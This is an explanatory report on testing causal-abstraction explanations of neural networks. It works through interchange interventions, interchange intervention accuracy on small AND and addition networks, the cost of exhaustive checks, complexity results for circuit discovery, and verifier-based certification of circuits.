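# Testing causal explanations of neural networks when not every input and intervention can be checked

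## What it means for a simple algorithm to describe a network's internal causes

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on many numbers, called weights, which training adjusts until the program does its task well. Between input and output, small units called neurons compute intermediate numbers, called activations, from the activations that come before. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to explain this computation in terms a person can follow. A typical explanation is a short algorithm, such as adding the first two numbers, storing the result, and then adding the third. Researchers check the explanation by changing activations and comparing the effect with what the algorithm predicts. If the two match in every case, the algorithm is a *causal abstraction* of the network. A network of realistic size has too many cases to check, so researchers check a sample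 and report a score.

As a blog post from the Stanford AI Lab points out, neural networks are closed and deterministic, and anyone with the weights can follow every arithmetical step. But a person can't tell from a list of a billion multiplications whether the network will handle an unfamiliar kind of input or treat two groups of people alike. A short algorithm might help them predict this, provided that it accurately describes what goes on inside the network.

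Researchers can't tell from a network's outputs alone whether an algorithm describes its internal causes. A network that adds three numbers correctly might add the first two and then the third, add the last two and then the first, or add all three at once. The outputs are the same in each case, so researchers have to intervene in the middle of the computation to tell these possibilities apart.

### Causal models and alignments

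In *Causal Abstraction*, Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023) define a causal model as a set of variables, each with a range of possible values, and a rule for each variable that determines its value from the values of the others. This definition covers both algorithms and networks, so the two can be compared.

The addition example comes from Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*. The inputs are three whole numbers x, y and z, each from 0 to 9. The algorithm has two intermediate variables and an output:

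- S₁ = x + y, the partial sum
- w = z, a copy of the third number
- S₂ = S₁ + w, the output

A network that does the same task is also a causal model, but a much bigger one. Its variables are its neurons, and the rule for computing each neuron's value is usually to take a weighted sum of earlier activations and apply a fixed function to it.

An intervention on a causal model replaces the rule for a variable with a constant. If S₁ is set to 9, for example, the output is 9 + w regardless of x and y. In a neural network, the same operation means overwriting some activations partway through a run and letting the rest of the run continue from there. Economists and neuroscientists can rarely intervene this precisely, but an experimenter studying a neural network can read and set every internal quantity exactly.

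The *high-level model* is the simple causal model that a researcher proposes as the explanation, in this case the three-line algorithm. It can explain a particular network only after the researcher specifies which parts of the network correspond to which variables. This correspondence, called the *alignment*, assigns each variable its own set of neurons, with no neuron in two sets, and may leave some neurons out.

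An alignment also needs a mapping from activations to the algorithm's values, since a neuron might hold 0.45 where the algorithm has "true". For these tests, the mapping comes from ordinary runs. The activations the network produces on an input represent the value that the high-level variable has on that input. Several activation patterns can therefore represent the same value. If one pattern would have to represent two different values, the alignment has already failed.

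### One interchange intervention, step by step

An *interchange intervention* runs a model on one input, the *base input*, while fixing some internal state to the value it has when the model runs on another input, the *source input*.

In Geiger and colleagues' example, the base is (1, 2, 3) and the source is (4, 5, 6). On the base, the high-level model computes S₁ = 3 and w = 3, and outputs 6. On the source, it computes S₁ = 9. When the model runs on the base again with S₁ fixed at 9, w is still 3, so the output is 9 + 3 = 12.

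The researcher then tests the network. Suppose the alignment places S₁ at a location L₁ in a hidden layer. The researcher runs the network on the source input (4, 5, 6) and records the activations at L₁, then runs it on (1, 2, 3), overwrites L₁ with the recorded activations, and reads the output. The network passes if it outputs 12. An output of 6 would suggest that nothing downstream uses L₁, and 15 would suggest that L₁ carried the source's whole sum, including the third number. Neither input adds up to 12, so the network can't pass if the swap has no effect or if it just copies the source's answer.

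Still, passing this one test establishes very little, because the output would also be 12 if L₁ held a different sum. If L₁ holds y + z and the network adds x at the end, the swap brings in 5 + 6 = 11, the base supplies x = 1, and the output is 12. If L₁ holds x + z, the source supplies 10 and the base supplies 2, which also makes 12. The totals match because each number in the source is 3 more than its counterpart in the base. The Stanford post uses the base (1, 3, 5) with the same source, which distinguishes the three hypotheses. The output should be 14 if L₁ holds x + y, 12 if it holds y + z, and 13 if it holds x + z.

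### The exact claim and the score

The remedy is to demand agreement on all pairs. Write H(b, s) for the output of the high-level model on base b when a chosen variable takes its value from source s. Write N(b, s) for the output of the network on b when the neurons aligned with that variable take their activations from s. The network's raw output may be a list of scores where the algorithm has a single answer, so let κ be the translation from one to the other, for instance "take the answer with the highest score". The exact claim for that variable is then

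**H(b, s) = κ(N(b, s)) for every pair of inputs b and s.**

In the addition example, the researcher must show this for both S₁ and w. If it holds for both, the algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network under that alignment. The claim is false if the two sides differ on even one pair.

Trained networks seldom pass such a test without exception, and a bare "false" doesn't distinguish a near miss from nonsense. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks*, therefore report *interchange intervention accuracy* (IIA), the share of matched interchange interventions after which network and high-level model give the same output. For one source input and n possible inputs the formula is

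**IIA = (1/n²) · Σ 1[H(b, s) = κ(N(b, s))],**

where the sum runs over all n² ordered pairs (b, s), and the bracket 1[…] counts 1 if the equality inside it holds and 0 if it doesn't. The order matters, because using b as the base and s as the source is a different experiment from the reverse. An IIA of 1 over all pairs is just the exact claim again.

Some of these pairs use the same input as base and source. The swap then replaces activations with themselves, so it only tests whether the network gives the right answer in an ordinary run. Geiger and colleagues note in their 2023 paper that IIA restricted to such pairs is ordinary accuracy, so only the other pairs can make IIA more informative than a behavioural test.

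Intervening on a network can reveal a mismatch with the algorithm that correct outputs and a successful probe would miss. The appendix of the 2021 paper gives an example with three hidden neurons: the first holds x + y, the second x + y + z, and the third z. The output neuron copies the second and gives the other two a weight of zero, so the network always adds correctly. A *probe* (a small separate model trained to read information off activations) could recover the partial sum x + y from the first neuron without error, but the output doesn't depend on that neuron. Replacing its activation on the base input (1, 2, 3) with its activation on the source input (4, 5, 6) changes it from 3 to 9, but the output stays at 6, where the algorithm requires 12.

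Under this alignment, the intervention never changes the network's output, so a test passes only if the source has the same partial sum as the base. This is true for 670 of the 10,000 ways to choose two digits for the base and two for the source. The network's IIA for S₁ is therefore 6.7%, even though its ordinary accuracy is 100%.

A second network differs from the first only in its output weights, so that its output neuron adds the first and third neurons and ignores the second. The two networks have the same hidden activations and outputs on every input, so a probe would return identical results for both. In the second network, the interchange intervention gives 9 + 3 = 12. For every pair of inputs, it gives the sum of x and y from the source and z from the base. The algorithm therefore describes the internal causes of the second network but not those of the first.

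### A network that computes AND and fails the test

In the adding network, the neuron in question did nothing. The 2022 paper by Geiger and colleagues gives a more instructive example of failure, in which both hidden neurons do roughly the right job. The network has two inputs, two hidden neurons and one output, and its task is logical AND, which is true only when both inputs are true.

Let p and q be the inputs, with 1 for true and 0 for false. The weights into the first hidden neuron are [0.45, 0.05] and those into the second are [0.05, 0.5]. The output weights are [1, 1] and the bias, a constant added at the end, is −1. So

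- h₁ = 0.45p + 0.05q
- h₂ = 0.05p + 0.5q
- output = h₁ + h₂ − 1, which reads as true if it is above 0.

There are four possible inputs, with T for true and F for false:

| Input | h₁ | h₂ | Output | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (T, T) | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.05 | true |
| (T, F) | 0.45 | 0.05 | −0.50 | false |
| (F, T) | 0.05 | 0.50 | −0.45 | false |
| (F, F) | 0 | 0 | −1 | false |

All four answers are right, and there is no fifth input on which the network could go wrong.

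The high-level model has a variable V₁ for the truth value of the first input, a variable V₂ for that of the second, and an output that is true when both are true. The obvious alignment pairs h₁ with V₁ and h₂ with V₂. The weights also make it look plausible, since each neuron depends mostly on its own input.

Suppose we swap V₁, with (F, T) as the base and (T, F) as the source. In the high-level model, V₁ takes the value true from the source and V₂ keeps the value true from the base, so the output should be true. In the network, h₁ takes the value 0.45 from the source and h₂ keeps the value 0.50 from the base. The output is 0.45 + 0.50 − 1 = −0.05, which counts as false.

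Four inputs make 16 ordered pairs, and there are two variables to swap, so the complete test consists of 32 interchange interventions. Six of them fail. In each of the six the high-level model gives true and the network gives false:

| Swapped variable | Base | Source | Network's output |
|---|---|---|---|
| V₁ | (F, T) | (T, F) | 0.45 + 0.50 − 1 = −0.05 |
| V₁ | (F, T) | (T, T) | 0.50 + 0.50 − 1 = 0 |
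| V₁ | (T, T) | (T, F) | 0.45 + 0.55 − 1 = 0 |
| V₂ | (T, F) | (F, T) | 0.45 + 0.50 − 1 = −0.05 |
| V₂ | (T, T) | (F, T) | 0.50 + 0.50 − 1 = 0 |
| V₂ | (T, F) | (T, T) | 0.45 + 0.55 − 1 = 0 |

The other 26 of the 32 tests pass, which gives the IIA of 81.25% that Geiger and colleagues report. Four of the six failures are exact ties, where the network outputs 0, which is read as false. If 0 were read as true, only two tests would fail and the IIA would be 93.75%. The behavioural test doesn't settle which reading is right, because none of the four ordinary inputs produces an output of 0.

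The two small weights of 0.05 cause the failures. When both inputs are true, the large weights contribute 0.45 + 0.50 = 0.95, which is less than the 1 needed to cancel the bias. The total exceeds 1 only because each neuron also receives 0.05 from the *other* input. So h₁ depends on the second input as well as the first. The dictionary for V₁ counts both 0.50 and 0.45 as "true", but h₁ is 0.50 only when the second input is also true, and the output depends on that difference. After a swap, the network outputs true only if the base and source inputs were both (T, T).

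The network's score of 81.25% is not much better than the 75% it would get by answering false to every test. The high-level model gives false in 24 of the 32 tests and true in the other eight. The network passes only two of those eight, the two in which (T, T) is both base and source and the swap changes nothing.

The failing case above puts the network in a state, h₁ = 0.45 with h₂ = 0.50, that no input can produce, as the paper notes, and the same is true of the other five failing cases. These failures don't affect whether the network can be trusted to compute AND, since it gives the right answer on all four possible inputs. But the explanation also claimed that h₁ carries the first input's truth value to the output and h₂ the second's, and the failures show that this claim is wrong. Someone who believed it might fix h₁ at 0.45 to make the first input count as true, and would then get a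 wrong answer on (F, T).

The defect is also easy to remove. Geiger and colleagues train the network on the failing intervention, with the high-level model's output as the target, a method they call interchange intervention training. A single update raises the large weights to 0.5012 and 0.5512, changes the bias to −0.9488, and slightly raises the output weights, to 1.0231 and 1.0256. The intervention that gave −0.05 now gives about 0.13, and all 32 tests pass. The answers on the four ordinary inputs do not change, so the original and retrained networks behave identically, but the algorithm is a causal abstraction of only the retrained one.

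This verdict on the original network applies only to the neuron-by-neuron alignment. The 2023 paper by Geiger and colleagues also allows swaps of quantities that are spread over several neurons, and the original network passes with such a swap. The two equations for h₁ and h₂ can be solved for p and q, so a researcher can change the part of the hidden state that reflects p and leave the part that reflects q alone. The result is always a state that some ordinary input produces, and the network is right on those inputs. Both truth values are therefore present in the hidden layer and have the causal role that the algorithm gives them, but they don't sit in two separate neurons.

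The 32 tests settle at least the neuron-by-neuron claim. Swapping both variables at once, each from a different source, would add nothing, because h₁ and h₂ have only four possible values each and the single swaps already cover all 16 combinations. The 2023 paper describes a somewhat larger case, a hand-built network that takes two pairs of shapes and decides whether the shapes match in both pairs or in neither. With three shapes there are 81 possible inputs, still few enough for a program to run every interchange intervention, including those with two sources, and confirm that the algorithm and the network always agree. This certainty is possible because both networks have very few possible inputs, unlike a network that reads ordinary text or images.

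## How many tests a complete check would need

The shape-matching network has 81 possible inputs because each of its four positions can hold any of three shapes. Three digits give 10 × 10 × 10 = 1,000 inputs. The number of possible inputs to a language model is calculated the same way, but each position has far more options. GPT-2, released by OpenAI in 2019, reads text as a string of *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed list of 50,257. Twenty tokens make roughly one sentence, and there are 50,257²⁰, or about 10⁹⁴, strings of that length. A computer that had run a billion tests a second since the Big Bang would have finished fewer than 10²⁷ of these tests.

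Nearly all of these strings are gibberish, and most explanations concern a single task, so a researcher can reasonably leave most of them out. But even a sentence template with five blanks and 100 suitable words for each has 10¹⁰ inputs.

### Pairs, triples and longer combinations

An interchange intervention needs a base input and a source input, so n inputs give n² tests for each variable. For the template, that is 10²⁰ tests per variable, which would take about three million years at a million tests a second.

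The number of tests grows again if a test swaps several variables at once, each from its own source. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) defines IIA for this general case. The sum runs over every choice of one base and k sources, so the divisor is nᵏ⁺¹ instead of n².

| Task | Inputs | Tests with one source | Tests with two sources |
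|---|---|---|---|
| AND | 4 | 16 | 64 |
| Two pairs of shapes | 81 | 6,561 | 531,441 |
| Three digits | 1,000 | 10⁶ | 10⁹ |
| 20 GPT-2 tokens | 10⁹⁴ | 10¹⁸⁸ | 10²⁸² |

These counts are for one choice of variables to swap. A complete check of the adding algorithm would swap S₁ alone, w alone, and both together, for a total of 1,002,000,000 tests. Geiger and colleagues also define *recursive* interchange interventions, which take the swapped-in value from a run that itself contained a swap and so require choosing further inputs.

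Single swaps were enough for the AND network, whose two hidden neurons were both in the alignment, but they are not always enough. Suppose another network has a third hidden neuron that the alignment leaves out. Let h₁ = p and h₂ = q, and let h₃ be 1 if at least one input is true and 0 otherwise. The output is true if h₁ + h₂ + h₃ is above 2.5, so all three neurons have to be 1.

This network computes AND correctly and passes all 32 possible single swaps. A single swap leaves either h₁ or h₂ as the base set it, so if both are 1 after the swap, the base had at least one true input and h₃ is 1 too. But suppose a double swap on the base (F, F) takes h₁ from (T, F) and h₂ from (F, T). The algorithm gives true, while in the network h₃ is still 0, the sum is 2, and the output is false. Four of the 64 double swaps fail in this way.

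### Places to intervene

So far the alignment has been fixed. To show that the network doesn't implement the algorithm anywhere, a researcher has to rule out all the other alignments as well.

The smallest version of GPT-2 and the standard version of BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, both represent each token at each layer by a vector of 768 numbers. Such a vector has 2⁷⁶⁸ subsets of coordinates, or about 10²³¹. A variable might in principle occupy any of them, so a complete check would need a full set of swaps for each subset.

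A variable also doesn't have to occupy whole coordinates, as the first AND network showed. Geiger, Wu and colleagues give another example with two hidden neurons, in which the weights rotate the input pair (p, q) by 20 degrees. Some swaps of single neurons fail, but every swap succeeds if the researcher rotates the hidden state back by 20 degrees, makes the swap, and rotates it forward again.

With two neurons, the only choice is an angle, but there are infinitely many angles. In a larger layer with 768 dimensions, specifying a 256-dimensional subspace takes 256 × 512 = 131,072 numbers. Geiger and colleagues try subspaces of this size, among others, in BERT. They use optimisation to look for a good subspace because the possible subspaces can't all be listed.

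Even then, they search only the vector of a single token, a marker that BERT uses for classification, because the rotation matrix for all tokens together would be too large. The matrix has about 590,000 entries (768²) for one token and would have about 236 million for 20 tokens. In their 2021 paper, Geiger and colleagues call testing every location intractable, and they consider only the activations at a few relevant tokens for each variable. A negative result from such a study therefore applies only to the places searched.

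### Values to put there

A tester must also choose what values to write into the chosen place. The formal definition in *Finding Alignments* requires agreement for every input and every intervention on the network, but activations are real numbers, so the possible interventions can't all be listed. If a computer stores each number in 32 bits, the list is finite, but a vector of 768 such numbers still has up to 10⁷³⁹⁸ settings.

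Interchange interventions use only values that some input produces, which leaves at most 1,000 settings for each location in the adding task. This restriction also makes the swapped-in states easier to interpret. Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025) point out in *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* that the theory of causal abstraction doesn't specify which interventions to evaluate. But if an input produced the swapped-in state, the input and the high-level model together determine what that state should mean. If an experimenter chooses arbitrary numbers instead, it is unclear which value of the high-level variable they stand for, and therefore what output the algorithm predicts.

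The cost is that the test leaves all other values unexamined. In the retrained AND network, h₁ is always 0, 0.05, 0.5012 or 0.5512. All 32 tests pass, but none of them sets h₁ to 0.3. This matters to anyone who intends to edit the network in other ways, for example by adding noise to activations or replacing them with their average over many inputs. Both can produce values that no input gives, and a perfect score on every interchange intervention wouldn't guarantee that the algorithm predicts the result. (The restriction applies to each location separately. A swap can still combine two ordinary values into a state that no input produces, as happened with 0.45 and 0.50 in the original AND network.)

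Recent papers use different names for the restricted claim. *Causal and Compositional Abstraction* (2026) introduces the name *interchange abstraction* for it and reserves "constructive abstraction" for a stronger relation that also covers other values. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) treats constructive abstraction as limited to what happens in the model on its actual inputs. "Constructive abstraction" can therefore refer to either the stronger or the weaker claim, and only the weaker one reduces to a list of swaps.

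### What researchers can afford

In 2021, Geiger and colleagues studied a BERT model that judges whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. Because the number of tests grows with the square of the number of inputs, they sampled 1,000 examples and ran all 1,000 × 1,000 ordered pairs. That made a million interventions for each variable at each location they tried. Collecting the source activations takes only 1,000 ordinary runs, but every pair needs its own run from the swapped layer onwards. With 10,000 examples, there would have been 100 million pairs.

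The other option is to sample pairs directly, which Geiger and colleagues (2022) describe as the usual way to approximate IIA. A million tests can then draw on many more than 1,000 different inputs, though each input appears in only a few tests.

Research on *circuits*, which claims that a subset of the network's components and connections carries out a task, also requires many tests. To score a connection exactly, a researcher replaces the value it carries with its value on another input and measures how much the output changes. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, put the number of network runs at 2 × connections × samples, since each score compares a run with the replacement to a run without it. A network with 30,000 connections and 1,000 samples would need 60 million runs. This test pairs each input with only one other input and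 changes only one connection at a time, whereas testing every possible set of connections would mean testing 2³⁰⁰⁰⁰ sets.

Méloux and colleagues could feasibly compute exact scores only for the smallest GPT-2, on two tasks. One was indirect object identification (IOI), in which the model completes a sentence with the name of the person who receives something. In the other, the model supplies a year later than the one in the prompt. For larger models they used a standard shortcut that estimates a replacement's effect from gradients, which measure how the output responds to very small changes. The shortcut made the scores less reliable. Across inputs, the standard deviation of a connection's score was often close to half the mean when computed exactly, and often larger than the mean when estimated from gradients.

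### Why grouping inputs doesn't solve the problem

An algorithm usually ignores most of the detail in its inputs, which suggests a way to run fewer tests. One task in the 2022 paper uses a grid of four handwritten digits, where the top-left digit determines which of the other three is the answer. The images come from MNIST, a standard collection with 60,000 training images, so there are about 1.3 × 10¹⁹ possible grids. But the algorithm only uses which digit each image shows, and there are 10,000 combinations of four digits, so one option is to test one grid for each combination.

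But this assumes the network treats every handwritten 7 the same way, which is part of what the test has to establish. Only the high-level model is guaranteed to treat the members of a group alike, because it is defined that way.

The original AND network shows how badly this can go. To test V₁, group the sources by their first input and the bases by their second, since the algorithm's prediction depends on nothing else. Do the reverse for V₂. Let (T, T) represent every "true" group and (F, F) every "false" group. This reduces the 32 tests to eight:

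| Swapped variable | Base | Source | Network's output | Algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V₁ | (T, T) | (T, T) | 0.50 + 0.55 − 1 = 0.05 | true |
| V₁ | (T, T) | (F, F) | 0 + 0.55 − 1 = −0.45 | false |
| V₁ | (F, F) | (T, T) | 0.50 + 0 − 1 = −0.50 | false |
| V₁ | (F, F) | (F, F) | 0 + 0 − 1 = −1 | false |
| V₂ | (T, T) | (T, T) | 0.50 + 0.55 − 1 = 0.05 | true |
| V₂ | (T, T) | (F, F) | 0.50 + 0 − 1 = −0.50 | false |
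| V₂ | (F, F) | (T, T) | 0 + 0.55 − 1 = −0.45 | false |
| V₂ | (F, F) | (F, F) | 0 + 0 − 1 = −1 | false |

The network passes all eight tests, an IIA of 100%, even though the algorithm is not a causal abstraction of it under this alignment. If (T, F) had represented the sources whose first input is true, one test would have paired h₁ = 0.45 with h₂ = 0.55. The network would have output 0, which counts as false, and failed that test.

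Li, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Bucketing the Good Apples*, found the same kind of problem in a trained network. They fine-tuned the smallest GPT-2 to judge whether "(A and B) or C" is true, where A, B and C are comparisons between tokens, such as whether two of them are equal. They tested the hypothesis that a location in layer 7 holds the final answer, and got an IIA of about 0.78. When they sorted the inputs by which ones could be swapped successfully, they found two groups, one where A and B were both true and one where they weren't. Swaps mostly succeeded within each group but often failed between them.

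A further search found C at that same location, which explains why. Two inputs can both have the answer "true", one because C is true and the other because A and B are. The algorithm puts them in the same group, but the location holds "true" for one and "false" for the other. The numbers fit this reading fairly well. If the location holds only C, and A, B and C are independent and each true half the time, 81% of swaps should match the hypothesis. A researcher who grouped inputs by final answer and happened to pick representatives for which A and B weren't both true would have seen an almost perfect score.

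Grouping is safe if all members of a group produce exactly the same activations at the aligned location, because swapping in one member's activations then has the same effect as swapping in another's. In the adding network whose first neuron holds exactly x + y, the 1,000 inputs produce only 19 values there. But a researcher has to run every input once to confirm this, unless they can prove it from the weights. In a trained network, different inputs seldom produce exactly the same activations.

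### Cases small enough to test completely

A complete set of swaps is possible if the task has few inputs, even if the network is large. Pîslar and colleagues fine-tuned the smallest GPT-2, which has over 100 million weights, to add three numbers from 1 to 10. There are 1,000 such sums. For each candidate algorithm, they built a graph with one node per sum and weighted the link between each pair of sums 0, 0.5 or 1, depending on whether neither, one or both of the possible swaps succeeded. This takes 999,000 swaps per algorithm. They did the same for a logic task with 64 inputs, which takes 4,032 swaps.

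These graphs include every input, so there is no sampling error. If every link has weight 1, the algorithm passes every single-source swap under that alignment, and one weaker link refutes it. In the addition task, no algorithm with a real intermediate step fitted perfectly in the layers between 4 and 11. The only perfect fit there was the trivial description, in which the network adds all three numbers at once. Although the check covered every input, it did not cover every subspace. At each layer, the researchers used optimisation to find one subspace of up to 256 dimensions, out of the 4,608 that six tokens have between them, and a better subspace may exist.

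A small change to the task can make a complete test impossible. Geiger, Wu and colleagues train a network on the shape-matching task, but represent each object by a random vector and evaluate the network on vectors that weren't used in training. The possible inputs can't all be listed, so the IIA of 100% that they report for their best alignment describes only the swaps they ran. *PLOT* (2026), a paper on locating variables inside networks, states the general rule that a high score is evidence for an alignment on the tested pairs, but can't prove on its own that the abstraction is exact.

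More than one explanation may pass even a complete check. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Maniu and colleagues (2025) trained a very small network on XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. The network was small enough for them to list every possible circuit and run each one on its own. They also counted 56 different logical formulas, up to a fixed depth, that compute XOR. They searched the activations for places that could hold the variables of either of two candidate algorithms, and found 159 perfect mappings, with some for each algorithm.

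## Whether proofs can replace enumeration

A single argument can cover every case, so certainty can be possible even when there are too many cases to check. For the adding network whose output neuron sums its first and third hidden neurons, the weights alone are enough to prove that all million swaps of S₁ succeed, and the same argument would work for hundred-digit numbers.

That network is easy to reason about because someone chose its weights by hand. There may be no argument this short for a trained network, and if there is one, someone still has to find it.

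### Why no method is fast on every network

A problem is *NP-hard* if a fast method for solving it would also give a fast method for every problem whose proposed solutions a computer can check quickly. "Fast" means the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. Most computer scientists believe no NP-hard problem has a fast method.

Checking a network against an algorithm on all inputs is NP-hard, even if the algorithm is trivial. Neurons can act as AND, OR and NOT gates, so a network can be built to evaluate any logical formula. If the high-level model always answers false, the network agrees with it on every input only if no input satisfies the formula. Deciding whether any input satisfies a formula is the textbook NP-hard problem. The exact claim includes this comparison because it covers pairs in which the base and source are the same input.

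Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, prove hardness results for the questions researchers ask about circuits. They study multi-layer perceptrons, in which every neuron in one layer feeds every neuron in the next, and treat single neurons as the components. Most of their questions have a local version, about one input or a given list of inputs, and a global version, about all possible inputs.

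| Question | Local | Global |
|---|---|---|
| Sufficient circuit: do some u neurons or fewer give the network's output on their own? | NP-complete | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Ablation: can removing u neurons or fewer change the output? | NP-complete | NP-hard |
| Clamping: can fixing u neurons or fewer at a given value change the output? | NP-complete | NP-hard |
| Patching: can k neurons or fewer, with activations from a source, give every base the source's output? | NP-complete | NP-hard |
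| Necessary circuit: do some k neurons or fewer overlap with every sufficient circuit? | NP-hard | NP-hard |
| Robustness: does the output survive the removal of any k neurons from a given set? | coNP-complete | coNP-hard |
| Gnostic neurons: do at least k neurons respond to one list of inputs and not to another? | fast | open |

NP-complete problems are the NP-hard ones whose proposed solutions are quick to check. The "co" in coNP reverses the roles of yes and no, so a proposed counterexample is quick to check instead. Most researchers believe that Σ₂ᵖ-complete problems are harder still, and the first row shows why. Checking a proposed circuit on one input only requires running the circuit and the network once each. Checking it on all inputs is already a hard problem, and the global search has to solve that problem while also searching for the circuit.

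The proof that a local sufficient circuit is hard to find starts with the problem of finding three people in a group who all know one another. You can build a network with one input neuron, one neuron for each person, one for each pair who know each other, and one output neuron. The input switches on every person's neuron. A pair's neuron comes on only if the neurons for both people are on, and the output is 1 if at least three pair neurons are on. Any circuit of eight neurons that still outputs 1 must consist of the input, the output, three pairs and the three people they connect. Finding the circuit therefore means finding three people who all know one another, and nobody knows a fast method for this problem when three is replaced by an arbitrary number.

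The question in this example concerns a single input, so the difficulty comes from the number of possible circuits, not the number of inputs. The network has only four layers, and its connection weights are all 0 or 1, so the problem is no easier in general for shallow networks with small weights.

Adolfi and colleagues examine that last point systematically. A hard problem is *fixed-parameter tractable* if the steep growth in its running time depends only on some quantity, so it can be manageable when that quantity stays small in practice. They consider the number of layers, the number of input and output neurons, the largest weight and bias, and the size of the circuit. Searching for a sufficient circuit remains hard even when all of these are small at once. The problems of ablation, clamping, patching and finding necessary circuits also remain hard when similar sets of quantities are small.

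For these five questions, the proofs also rule out two kinds of approximation: fast methods that always come within a fixed number of neurons of the best solution, and methods that come as close as the user likes in exchange for more time. They also rule out three kinds of probabilistic method, including one that is always fast and gives the right answer with high probability. These results assume standard conjectures, such as that no fast method solves NP-hard problems. They don't cover methods that stay within a fixed multiple of the best solution, such as one that always finds a circuit at most twice the smallest size.

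### The questions that have fast answers

A computer can find gnostic neurons by running the network on each input and comparing activations with a threshold. Finding a *quasi-minimal* circuit is also tractable, and more useful. Such a circuit reproduces the network's output on a given input and contains at least one neuron whose removal would break it. The search starts from the full network, which works, and an empty one, which doesn't. It removes half the neurons in a fixed order and tests the rest, then removes more if the test succeeds or restores some if it fails. It stops when removing one more neuron would break the circuit. With 30,000 components, this takes about 15 tests.

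Any number of the other neurons, however, may be superfluous. In 2023, Conmy and colleagues published an automated method that goes through a network's components one at a time and removes those whose removal changes the output little. Adolfi and colleagues suggest that this method is suited to finding circuits of this weaker kind. That would help explain why such methods sometimes return circuits with unnecessary parts.

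A quasi-minimal version of patching is also fast for a given list of inputs. Robustness is feasible to check if the set of neurons to remove is small, because a computer can try every subset, and ten neurons have only 1,024 subsets. For the global version to be feasible, the number of input neurons must also be small.

### What the hardness results leave open

Worst-case hardness means that no fast method works on every network. The acquaintance network was built only to encode a hard problem, and a method could fail on it while working on every network that anyone has trained. The results also describe how running time grows as problems get larger, not how long a method would take on any particular network. Programs that solve logical formulas often work reasonably well in practice despite the worst case. Adolfi and colleagues point out that the local NP-complete questions can be translated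 into such formulas for those programs to solve, an option that the global sufficient-circuit question lacks.

They also accept that trained networks might have a structure that makes the search easier. If a network contains many redundant circuits for the same behaviour, a search is more likely to find one. But the behaviour then has several candidate explanations, much as Méloux and colleagues found many perfect mappings in their XOR network.

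Adolfi and colleagues nevertheless think the evidence is against this optimistic possibility, because existing methods often disagree and return circuits that don't behave like the network. This evidence seems weaker to me than they suggest, since a poor method can fail on an easy problem.

 It shows that the present methods are unreliable, and leaves open how hard the trained networks are.

They argue that the gap between local and global questions partly explains why a circuit can match a network on a test set and fail elsewhere. The simpler explanation that nobody tested the circuit elsewhere may be enough in many cases.

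### Certifying a circuit over a continuous region

A researcher who already has a candidate circuit can try to prove that it agrees with the network, at least for inputs close to known ones. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, do this with a *neural network verifier*. This is a program that takes a network, a region of inputs and a condition on the outputs, and tries to prove that no input in the region violates the condition. The procedure has five steps:

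1. The researcher chooses a region, for instance all images whose pixels each differ from those of a given photograph by at most a small amount.
2. A program copies the circuit and holds every component outside it at a constant, such as zero.
3. The program places this copy beside the full network and feeds both from the same input layer, which makes them one larger network with two sets of outputs. Hadad and colleagues call this a *siamese encoding*.
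4. The researcher sets a tolerance δ. An input violates the condition if the two sets of outputs differ by more than δ.
5. The verifier computes bounds on the outputs that hold throughout the region. If the bounds exclude every violation, they certify the circuit.

In the first AND network, a bound can cover infinitely many inputs. Suppose p and q can take any value from 0 to 1, and the circuit drops the two connections with weight 0.05. The network's output is 0.50p + 0.55q − 1 and the circuit's is 0.45p + 0.50q − 1. The difference is 0.05p + 0.05q, which is always between 0 and 0.1, so the circuit is certified for δ = 0.1 without running either one.

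The proof has to use the fact that both outputs come from the same p and q. The network's output ranges from −1 to 0.05 and the circuit's from −1 to −0.05, and from these ranges alone one could prove only that the outputs differ by at most 1.05. Even a tolerance of δ = 0.1 doesn't guarantee the same answer, because at p = q = 1 the network gives 0.05, which counts as true, and the circuit gives −0.05, which counts as false.

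Most networks apply a function such as max(0, x) at each neuron. A verifier can enclose this function between straight lines and carry the resulting bounds through the network. The bounds remain valid but become looser, so the verifier may fail to certify a circuit that agrees with the network.

To find a circuit, Hadad and colleagues start with the whole network and try removing each component in turn, leaving it out only if the verifier can certify what remains. They compare this with the same procedure using sampled inputs, and build 100 circuits for each of four image tasks. The components are neurons for MNIST and convolutional filters (groups of neurons that detect one pattern across an image) for the other three tasks.

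| Task | Components, sampled / certified | Average time, sampled / certified | Sampled circuits that hold throughout the region |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, small photographs | 16.5 / 19.2 | 0.23 s / 50 min | 46.5% |
| MNIST, handwritten digits | 12.6 / 15.8 | 0.31 s / 10 min | 19.2% |
| GTSRB, traffic signs | 28.9 / 29.6 | 0.11 s / 17 min | 27.6% |
| TaxiNet, runway images | 5.8 / 6.8 | 0.01 s / 3 min | 9.5% |

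The certified circuits all hold throughout the region because the procedure accepts no others. In every task, over half of the sampled circuits fail, although the certified ones need at most about three more components on average. Agreement on the sampled images poorly predicted agreement on very similar images.

A second guarantee concerns the components outside the circuit. Researchers often test a circuit by *resample ablation*, which replaces an outside component's output with its output on another input. Hadad and colleagues certify that the circuit stays within δ of the network for every state the outside components can take on inputs in a region. In the report's terms, the bases come from a finite list and the sources from a continuous region. This took an average of 90 minutes per circuit on CIFAR-10 and three minutes on TaxiNet. When they instead set the outside components to zero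 or to their average values, between 33% and 63% of the resulting circuits met the same standard.

A verifier can check both guarantees together, letting the base and source inputs each vary over a region. This still doesn't establish causal abstraction, because the certificate compares a network with a part of itself and doesn't identify which variable of an algorithm any component represents.

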